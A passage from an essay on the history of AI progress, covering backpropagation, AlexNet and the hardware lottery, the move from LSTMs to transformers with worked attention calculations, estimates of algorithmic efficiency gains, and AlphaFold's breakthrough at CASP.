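The idea behind backpropagation was much older than 1986. Control engineers had used similar calculations since the early 1960s. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, Schmidhuber (2014) traces the efficient general method to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. He credits a 1981 paper by Paul Werbos with first applying the method to them. David Parker and Yann LeCun independently found variants in the mid-1980s. Few people noticed the earlier work. According to the survey *Automatic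 differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Werbos's contribution received little recognition until Parker came across it.

### The second quiet period

Interest in neural networks rose quickly after 1986 and then faded in the 1990s. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton blames the support vector machine, a method that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Support vector machines did better than backpropagation at recognising handwritten digits, which had been a showcase for neural networks. They were also easier to use. Their training problem has no local minima worse than the global minimum, and they ran well on the ordinary computers and small data sets of the time.

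Deep networks, those with many layers, had another problem. The slope of the smooth curve above is never more than 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at each layer. Over eight layers, the slopes alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least 65,000, so the first layers hardly learn unless large weights compensate.

Some researchers continued to work on neural networks. The LSTM, a network for sequences, appeared in 1997, and LeCun's group published LeNet, a network that reads handwritten digits, in 1998. LeNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. This largely solves Rosenblatt's problem with the square, because a network that has learned to detect a feature on the left can also detect it on the right.

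### Data, graphics processors and better training

In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs from the web that online workers had helped to label. According to a history by Pinecone, a database company, most researchers dismissed it as too large and complex because their programs already struggled with a dozen categories. An annual contest based on ImageNet began in 2010, and its main task used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

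Graphics processors, made for video games, perform many simple calculations at once, as neural networks require. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, software for running general calculations on its graphics processors. In 2009, Rajat Raina and colleagues at Stanford reported using graphics processors to train some networks up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary processor.

Researchers also improved training. The rectified linear unit, which several groups promoted in 2010 and 2011, outputs its weighted sum if positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 when that sum is positive, so the training signal no longer shrinks at every layer. Dropout, introduced in 2012, switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step. This prevents the network from relying too heavily on particular combinations of units and makes it less likely to memorise the training images.

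### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto combined all of this in AlexNet, their entry to the 2012 ImageNet contest. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, which had 60 million parameters in five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. The network was too big for the memory of one graphics processor, so they split it between two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards and trained it in five to six days.

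The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet's result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's own data gave an error rate of 16.4 per cent.

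AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses 16.4 per cent as AlexNet's error rate. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points, from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011. AlexNet's improvement of 9.4 points was therefore about four years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of three years. The discontinuity is four years if the trend is exponential and six if one measures the inverse of the error rate.

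The jump looks less sudden alongside other results from the two previous years:

- In 2010, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland used a graphics processor to train an ordinary multilayer network on handwritten digits. Its error rate was 0.35 per cent, a record at the time.
- In 2011, the same laboratory's convolutional networks recognised German traffic signs more accurately than the people who took the same test.
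- Also in 2011, Microsoft researchers used a deep network to cut the errors in transcribing telephone conversations by about a third.

Anyone who followed these contests had good reason to expect neural networks to do well on larger images. The whole field saw the advance on ImageNet because AlexNet competed directly with the methods most computer vision researchers used.

### The hardware lottery

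*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. A good idea that does not suit them can look like a failure, which delays progress. Hooker expects the problem to grow as chips become more specialised, because pursuing ideas they were not made for becomes more expensive. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the same effect can speed up research by concentrating effort on what already runs well, and gives AlexNet and graphics processors as its example.

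Hooker's argument fits the years after 1986 well. The basic training method existed, but large networks were impractical until companies had developed fast parallel chips for games. The argument fits the 1960s less well, because Rosenblatt and the two Stanford groups built machines for their networks and still lacked a way to train more than one layer. Hardware did put them at a disadvantage. By about 1965, digital computers had overtaken the analogue technology that these machines used for their adjustable weights, and digital computers suited symbolic AI better than neural networks.

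*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can also influence hardware, by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so creating a market for those chips. This is realistic for a field with rich customers, but in 1990 neural-network researchers could hardly have offered chip makers a market as large as the one video games later provided.

### What more researchers could have changed

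If more researchers had worked on neural networks, they might have discovered backpropagation at least ten years earlier. The mathematics was available by 1970 at the latest, and several people later found the method independently, so anyone who knew the right mathematics and was interested in neural networks could have found it. But adding researchers might not have been enough, since three groups had failed to find it in the early 1960s. A control engineer might have helped them more than a fourth group with the same expertise.

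The naval officials doubted that more money would have made much difference. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt, told Olazaran that a larger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Denicoff thought that most research programmes make 80 or 90 per cent of their progress within a few years. Both had reason to defend their office's decisions, but Yovits's point about hardware is persuasive. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong essay, similarly argues that the silicon for useful neural networks would have been unaffordable twenty years earlier.

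A rough calculation supports them. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, could perform at most about 1.9 billion operations a second. AlexNet's two graphics cards had a combined peak of about 3.2 trillion. Even at full speed, the Cray-2 would have needed more than twenty years to train AlexNet. Additional machine learning researchers could have written more efficient programs, but they could not have made up for the lack of two decades of progress in chips.

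More people could have helped with the remaining pieces. Labelling photographs mostly takes labour, although it became much cheaper once the web supplied the pictures and online workers could sort them. Rectified linear units and dropout are simple enough that somebody could have tried them in the 1990s, but they help most in large networks, which few people could then afford to train. Once CUDA was available in 2007, a larger field might have produced something like AlexNet two or three years earlier. Discovering backpropagation sooner would probably have made little difference to that date, because researchers would still have had to wait for the hardware.

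## From the LSTM to the transformer, 1997 to 2017

After AlexNet, researchers had the hardware, data and training methods for large neural networks, but the leading networks for text could not make full use of the hardware. A convolutional network processes all parts of an image at once, which suits a graphics processor, but an LSTM has to process text one word at a time. The transformer removed this restriction in 2017.

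### How an LSTM carries information along a text

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its state, as a summary of what it has read. After each word, it calculates a new state from the old state and that word. Backpropagation has to pass through every step, so training the network on a 100-word text is like training a network with 100 layers. In a simple recurrent network, the training signal usually shrinks at each step, so the network hardly learns how an early word affects a much later one.

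Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM in 1997 to avoid this problem. It adds a memory, called the cell, which changes mainly by addition. In the version that became standard, each number c in the cell changes at step t as follows:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

Here gₜ is the new information. The forget gate fₜ determines how much of the old value remains, and the input gate iₜ determines how much new information enters. Both gates lie between 0 and 1. The network calculates them, and gₜ, from the current word and from its own output for the previous word. A third gate controls how much of the cell goes into the next output. (The design of 1997 had no forget gate. Schmidhuber and two colleagues added it a few years later.)

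Suppose a text begins "The keys to the old cabinet", and the next word should be "are" rather than "is". One number in the cell could rise to 1 at "keys" to record that the subject is plural. If the forget gate then stays at 0.99 and the input gate at 0, the number is still 0.96 at "cabinet", four words later. After 100 words it would be 0.37, or about 0.00003 if the forget gate were 0.9. The training signal shrinks by the same factors as it passes back through the cell, so an LSTM can learn from distant words if its forget gates stay close to 1.

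An LSTM's gates for word 100 depend on its output for word 99, which depends on its output for word 98, and so on. A graphics processor therefore can't start on word 100 until it has finished the first 99, however many calculations it can do at once. It can process several texts side by side, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) points out that memory limits how many long texts fit. Having to process words in order mattered more as the networks grew. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, used eight layers of LSTM cells to read a sentence and eight more to write the translation.

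### Attention in translation models

Early neural translation systems consisted of two recurrent networks. The encoder read the original sentence, and the decoder wrote the translation from the encoder's final state. That state had a fixed length, so a fifty-word sentence had to fit in the same space as a five-word one. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck.

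They kept the encoder's state at every word and let the decoder use all of them. Before writing each word, the decoder gives every state a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculates the weighted sum. To write the French word "chat", for example, it might put most of the weight on the state at "cat". Nobody has to label which words correspond, because backpropagation trains the weighting together with the rest of the network. *Pre-Translation for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) adds that the encoder read the sentence in both directions, so each state reflected the words before and after it.

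With attention, the network of 2014 translated English into French about as well as the best phrase-based system, an older kind of program that assembled translations from a table of phrases. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a gain of 5.0 BLEU points over similar networks without attention. BLEU scores how closely a program's output matches the wording of human translations, from 0 to 100. Both networks were still recurrent, so attention did not make their training parallel.

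### How the transformer works

Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, kept the attention and removed the recurrence. In their transformer, the words of a sentence also attend to one another, which researchers call self-attention. Each word starts as a vector (a list of numbers). The model multiplies it by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents which information is relevant to the word, the key represents which kind of information the word contains, and the value is the information to pass on. The formula is:

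Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

In the sentence "Mary hurt herself", the query for "herself" might be (2, 1, 0, 0). Keys in this example also have four numbers, so √dₖ is 2.

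| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (10, 10) |

The third column is the dot product: the model multiplies the query and key number by number and adds up the results. For "Mary", this gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4. The weight for "Mary" is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. The new vector for "herself" is the weighted sum of the values:

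0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (10, 10) = (7.55, 3.35)

About two thirds of the weight is on "Mary", so the new vector for "herself" contains information about who the word refers to. The model does the same for "Mary" and "hurt" with their own queries. None of these calculations depends on the result of another, so a graphics processor can do them all at once as a few large matrix multiplications.

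Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate. If the numbers in the queries and keys vary independently with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ. The keys in the 2017 transformer had 64 numbers, so without the division, scores would have had a typical size of about 8. The softmax would then have put nearly all the weight on one word, and small changes to the parameters would have had almost no effect, which would have slowed learning.

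A transformer needs several other parts. Each layer runs eight sets of attention calculations, called heads, side by side, and then applies a small ordinary network to each word separately. Attention doesn't account for word order, so the model adds a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position. In the decoder, a mask gives later words a weight of zero so that the model can't copy the next word during training instead of predicting it. The mask lets the model train on every position of a translation at once, although the finished model still writes one word at a time.

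Self-attention also needs a lot of computation for long texts. For n words with vectors of length d, the work per layer grows as n² × d, compared with n × d² for a recurrent layer. With d = 512, self-attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 words, but about ten times as many for a text of 5,000 words. Vaswani and colleagues worked on single sentences, where this was no disadvantage, but the computation needed for long texts later motivated much of the search for a successor.

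### The results of 2017

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors. The base model had 65 million parameters and took 12 hours to train. The big model had 213 million and took three and a half days. They estimated the training compute from the training time, the number of processors and the speed of each.

| System | English–German (BLEU) | English–French (BLEU) | Compute for English–German (FLOP) |
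|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, 2016 | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| LSTM with mixture of experts, 2017 | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Several convolutional networks combined, 2017 | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English–German, the base transformer beat every earlier system while using about a seventh of GNMT's compute. On English–French, which had eight times as many training sentences, it did worse than the older systems but used far less compute. The big model set a record there too, but by a small margin. One passage of the paper gives that score as 41.0 instead of 41.8, which would put the model slightly below the combined convolutional networks.

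The transformer also worked on a different task, analysing English grammar, with little adjustment. A four-layer version trained on only 40,000 sentences scored 91.3 out of 100, against 93.3 for the best specialised program in the comparison.

### Why the gain can grow with compute

A single number can fully describe a new method's compute-equivalent gain only if the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C / f(C).

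Suppose that the losses of two architectures follow these scaling laws:

- old: L = E + A × C^(−a)
- new: L = E + B × C^(−b)

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponents a and b determine how fast the rest of the loss falls. To find f, set the two losses equal, with C for the old architecture and C / f for the new one:

1. B × (C / f)^(−b) = A × C^(−a)
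2. (C / f)^b = (B / A) × C^a
3. C / f = (B / A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)
4. f(C) = (A / B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is constant. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute, even if nobody improves the new architecture further.

Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern transformer. With these figures, f(C) grows as C^0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Developers usually start from the compute they have for the transformer, and each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

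### What the experiments found

Gundlach's team first measured the effect of refinements to the transformer since 2017. They used ablation, changing one component of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer at a time and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's numbers before its calculations instead of after | 1.87 |
| The AdamW rule for adjusting parameters instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
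| A newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44 |
| A newer non-linear function (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the step size | under 1.05 |

Multiplying separate gains overstates their combined effect. When the team reverted four components together to imitate an early transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one, although the separate gains multiplied to 3.55. A second way of calculating the combined gain gave 2.7. A modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, where multiplication predicted 21.7. The team compares this to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't fit together.

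The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on web text. Only a small part of the difference between the two architectures was visible in the smallest models. To reach a loss 3.4 above the minimum E, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a loss 2.5 above the minimum, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. The imitation of an early transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer, so the later refinements hardly changed how the transformer scales.

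A second change whose value depends on scale was to the training method. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers with more compute mostly enlarge their models and add relatively little data. Under their formula, a developer with 100 times the compute would use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow equally, by ten times each in this example, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Kaplan's team had misjudged the balance partly because its experiments were small and its parameter count left out the part of the network that represents individual words.

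The mistake wasted more compute as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the Chinchilla rule saves. The saving is a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, which is uncertain for many models.

Combining all this, the team reconstructed the total gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its estimate for a typical notable model of 2023.

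| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their shares are ratios of logarithms. For example, log 352 / log 3,360 is 0.72. The first two changes together account for 88 per cent. "Everything else" includes a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The team took that factor from other publications. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that this gain also grows with compute and cites estimates of 7 and 20 times. Those estimates would make the total larger and the transformer's share smaller.

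### Comparison with the estimate of 22,000 times

The best-known estimate of progress in training methods is much higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a scaling law to published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The law assumes that each parameter and each token becomes more effective at a constant rate per year. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000.

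That is 6.5 times Gundlach's total. Better data could explain part of the difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They measured performance on ten fairly easy sets of questions rather than by loss, so their factors can't directly account for the difference. But the small factor for models is consistent with Gundlach's finding that refinements since 2017 have helped little at small scale.

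The 22,000 figure may also be too high. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain as large as 10,000 times between any two models in their data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that the method assumes every developer has equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill showed that relaxing this assumption could make the estimated yearly growth rate up to nine times lower.

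The two teams also disagree about the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimated its gain at 7.2 times, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare their figure of 77 times with one of 60 that they credit to Ho. But Ho's paper gives that figure as 61 and takes it from a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared the transformer with a 2014 translation model. Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Ho's model counts some of the improvement around 2017 as part of the general yearly trend, and it estimates one average effect across models of very different sizes.

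In Gundlach's reconstruction, the efficiency of transformers with mixture of experts has risen by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, simply because developers have trained larger models. Relative to an ordinary transformer of the same size, it has stayed at a constant factor of 2. A steady long-term trend can therefore result from one old invention and growing budgets, without new ideas. At a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from better methods could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain of chips over ten years if their performance doubles every two.

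### How reliable is the reconstruction?

The experiments used transformers with only 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP extends the fitted line by five orders of magnitude. The close fits within the measured range do not show that the same exponents hold for models a thousand times larger.

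Small errors in the exponents greatly change the total gain over such a wide range of compute. With the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860 times if the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger. An earlier version of the paper, which Forethought quotes, put the transformer's gain at 2017 compute at about 91 times instead of 77. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in these variations, so that conclusion is more certain than any of the totals.

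The choice of LSTM may have favoured the transformer. The team used a single layer, whereas GNMT had sixteen. One layer did better than two at the sizes they tested, but deeper LSTMs might do better in larger models. The team also cut off the LSTM's training signal after 32 tokens, which could have prevented it from learning longer connections. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large transformers, and nobody has done the same for LSTMs. But the training texts were all only 128 tokens long, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage on longer texts.

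Evidence from other groups is mixed. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech. Several other studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the architecture makes little difference to the scaling exponent. The transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, but any estimate of that advantage in today's largest models is little more than a guess.

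### One step or many?

The transformer combined ideas that researchers had already tried separately:

- Attention had improved translation since 2014.
- Residual connections came from image recognition in 2015. They add a layer's input to its output, so the training signal can pass back through many layers without shrinking. The LSTM's cell uses a similar principle.
- Layer normalisation, from 2016, rescales the numbers in each layer to a standard range, which makes training more stable.
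- Self-attention had worked in programs for reading comprehension and summarising, usually together with a recurrent network.

Other groups were also trying to remove recurrence. ByteNet (2016) and ConvS2S (2017) translated with convolutional networks, which process all words at once. But a convolution connects only nearby words, so linking distant ones takes several layers, while self-attention connects any two words in one layer.

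The new steps were to rely on self-attention alone, to use several heads and to divide the scores by √dₖ. The experiments of 2017 show that the details mattered. The base model lost 0.9 BLEU points with one head instead of eight, 1.2 without dropout, and 2.1 with two layers instead of six. Vaswani and colleagues didn't test the model without residual connections or normalisation, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from removing recurrence and how much from the borrowed parts.

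The improvement was also less abrupt than the transformer's later fame suggests. The best English–German score for a single system rose from 24.6 in September 2016 to 26.03 in January 2017 and 28.4 that June. By AI Impacts' formula for a linear trend, the last step is a discontinuity of less than two months of progress at the earlier rate. Two scores four months apart are a very poor basis for a trend, but they show that translation was already improving fast.

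The jump is larger when measured by compute. At Ho's rate of one halving every 8.4 months, a 7.2-fold gain equals about two years of progress and a 77-fold gain about four and a half. Both are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. But Ho's rate includes the years after 2017, and if the earlier rate was slower, the jump would equal more years of progress. Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the trend and found a marked difference between the years before and after the start of 2017, but only slight differences for other dividing years. They concluded that the evidence for a sudden acceleration was weak.

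Language modelling had not stalled before 2017 either. Researchers kept lowering the loss with larger LSTMs, better training and attention. Progress on the LSTM cell itself came closer to stalling. In 2016, a large comparison by Klaus Greff and colleagues found that most variants of the cell brought little benefit. The transformer was a substantially different design, but it produced a modest jump at first. Its advantage over the LSTM then seems to have grown for years as developers spent more on compute. Consistent with this, Ho's analysis attributes 79 per cent of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer to the larger number of parameters.

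### Could the transformer have come earlier?

In the last few years before 2017, hardware was already fast enough to train a transformer. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's K40 graphics processor, which came out in late 2013, sustains 3.7 trillion operations a second. At that speed, eight of them would have trained the base transformer in about 31 hours. In the 1980s, by contrast, hardware had held neural networks back.

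Between 2014 and 2017, researchers mainly lacked the right combination of ideas. A larger field could have tested more combinations. Other researchers were also trying to replace recurrence, so somebody else would probably have found a similar design before long. But residual connections came from image recognition in 2015 and layer normalisation from work on training methods in 2016, so more work on translation alone would probably have saved a year or two at most.

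## Protein structure prediction and AlphaFold

Three years after the transformer appeared, AlphaFold 2, a program made by the AI company Google DeepMind, ended a long stall in biology. It predicts a protein's shape from the order of its building blocks and, like the transformer, relies on attention.

### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The chain usually has several hundred residues, of 20 standard kinds, and its shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of residues cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, put the cost of one structure at roughly $100,000 to $300,000 and the time at months to years. Even a large American programme built for speed obtained structures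 for fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it selected.

Calculating the shape from the sequence would avoid the experiment, but no program can try every possible shape. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) cites a 1969 estimate by the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal that a chain of 100 residues has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, testing them all would take 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Researchers also lacked a formula accurate enough to pick the right shape from the many wrong ones that look almost as plausible.

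### CASP and its score

In 1994, computational biologists started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. Experimenters provide proteins whose structures they have not yet published. Participants see only the sequences and typically have three weeks to send in predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. The hardest targets resemble no known structure, so a program can't use a similar protein as a template.

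The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and measure how far each residue's central carbon atom is from its true position. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains, the score is the average of four percentages: the shares of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, about the size of a small atom. For a protein of 200 residues, the calculation might look like this:

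| Distance from true position | Residues within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ångström | 60 | 30 |
| 2 ångströms | 100 | 50 |
| 4 ångströms | 150 | 75 |
| 8 ångströms | 190 | 95 |

The score is (30 + 50 + 75 + 95) / 4 = 62.5. CASP's assessors have long treated a prediction that scores 90 as equivalent to a structure determined by experiment.

### Two decades of slow progress

The table combines figures from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* and AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020).

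| Contest | Best median score, all targets | Best score, hardest targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | – |
| 2002 | about 60 | – |
| 2016 | about 60 | about 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold 1) | over 10 per cent higher | just under 60 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 92.4 | 87.0 |

Hill and Stein report that the winners' average score rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. They describe this as the average for all targets, but it fits the other figures only if it covers just the hardest targets.

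The flat scores understate progress, because CASP chooses targets that challenge the methods of the time. There were also isolated successes. Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* describes a 2004 prediction that came within 1.5 ångströms of the real structure of one protein. But hard targets remained very difficult to predict. In 2014, 19 groups received laboratory measurements showing which residues were close together in some of these targets. *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry* reports that the score of the groups' first-choice models rose only from 36.4 to 38.1.

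The first broad improvement on hard targets came from comparing related proteins across species. These proteins usually have similar shapes, even where their sequences differ. Suppose residues 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. A mutation in one may spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so across many species the two positions tend to change together. A program that compares enough related sequences can use such pairs to infer which residues are in contact.

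In 2014, these predicted contacts produced what Moult (2016) called "a few spectacular" models of proteins without templates. One model, of a 256-residue protein, had an accuracy that CASP describes as unprecedented for that size. By 2016, predicted contacts were twice as accurate as in 2014, and models of proteins without templates had improved markedly. The stall was therefore already ending when DeepMind entered the contest.

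### AlphaFold 1

DeepMind started work on AlphaFold in 2016 and first entered CASP in 2018. *Before and after AlphaFold2* describes the 2018 method. A convolutional network used information from related sequences to estimate the distance between each pair of residues, with a probability for each range of distances. This is more informative than predicting only whether the residues touch. A separate procedure then adjusted a rough shape step by step until it matched the estimates as closely as possible.

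AlphaFold 1 won, but other groups were using similar methods. CASP attributes that year's improvement mainly to the use of deep learning to predict distances between residues, and cites work by Jinbo Xu and Sheng Wang as well as DeepMind's. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi credits a 2016 paper by Xu with the first real impact of deep learning on the field.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

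AlphaFold 1's network learned to predict distances, and its training took no account of the final shape. AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of the atoms directly, so training can reduce the error in the structure itself. Jumper and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a network with two main parts, the Evoformer and the structure module. A prediction works as follows:

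1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up in a table, with one row for each sequence and one column for each position in the chain.
2. It creates a second table with an entry for every pair of residues, which makes 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 residues. Each entry is a list of numbers that describes how the two residues relate to each other.
3. The Evoformer refines both tables in 48 rounds. In the first table, attention along a row relates different positions in one sequence, and attention down a column compares one position across organisms. Positions that change together alter the entry for that pair in the second table, which in turn affects the attention in the first.
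4. In each round, the Evoformer also updates the entry for every pair by looking at third residues. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart.
5. The structure module represents each residue as a triangle of three atoms from the protein's backbone. In eight rounds, it moves and rotates these triangles into place, and it then works out the positions of the remaining atoms.
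6. The program feeds the result back into the network three times to improve it. It also estimates how reliable the position of each residue is.

Earlier programs discarded the related sequences after using them to predict contacts. According to *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, AlphaFold 2 keeps the sequences so it can reinterpret them as its predicted shape improves.

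Jumper's team also found ways to learn from proteins of unknown structure. They trained the network to fill in hidden parts of the related sequences and used its most confident predictions as further training data.

### The size of the jump

AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 on the hardest targets in 2020. According to *Fortune*'s report, *In a major scientific breakthrough, A.I. predicts the exact shape of proteins*, the nearest competitor scored about 26 points lower. That competitor had roughly caught up with AlphaFold 1, so without DeepMind the field would probably have kept improving, but more slowly. AlQuraishi wrote that he had never expected to see science advance so fast, and that AlexNet's success in 2012 was incremental by comparison.

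If the two versions of AlphaFold count as a single jump, AI Impacts' formula makes it a discontinuity of roughly 50 years. The best overall score rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2016, or 0.6 points a year. At that rate, going from 60 to 92.4 would have taken about 55 years, but it took four. The exact figure means little, because the targets change with each contest and nearly all the earlier progress came before 2002.

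### What AlphaFold 2 depended on

AlphaFold 2 needed data that biologists had spent decades collecting. MobiHealthNews' *DeepMind AI's protein folding prediction achieves unprecedented accuracy* reports that DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 known structures. At $100,000 each, these would have cost $17 billion, although many are variants of one protein and were probably cheaper. They were available because biologists had shared structures in the public Protein Data Bank since the 1970s, and journals have required this since the 1990s.

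The related sequences came from DNA sequencing, which became much cheaper from the mid-2000s. According to The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale*, the biologist Martin Steinegger suggested one of the main sequence databases to DeepMind. Attention became a standard tool only after 2017. Training took a few weeks on DeepMind's computers, but few university groups could have afforded it. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that AlQuraishi and others needed millions of dollars' worth of computing to build an open equivalent, OpenFold, and turned to drug companies for the money.

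DeepMind came from outside the field, but it built on the field's idea of comparing related sequences. CASP gave it a clear target and a way to convince sceptics. Rosenblatt and Minsky had argued for years about what perceptrons could do, whereas most structural biologists were convinced within days by the results of CASP's blind test in 2020. John Moult, who founded CASP, said the problem was "in some sense" solved.

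Researchers used AI as a tool to end this stall. The network learned patterns in protein structures that nobody had been able to express as a formula, but people chose the problem, designed the Evoformer, decided how to measure errors in training and worked out from failed versions what to try next. The case is good evidence that machine learning can end a stall in a field with many solved examples and a reliable test, but it provides little evidence that an AI system could do the work of Jumper's team. Inventing a better architecture for language models would be closer to that work.

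### What remained unsolved

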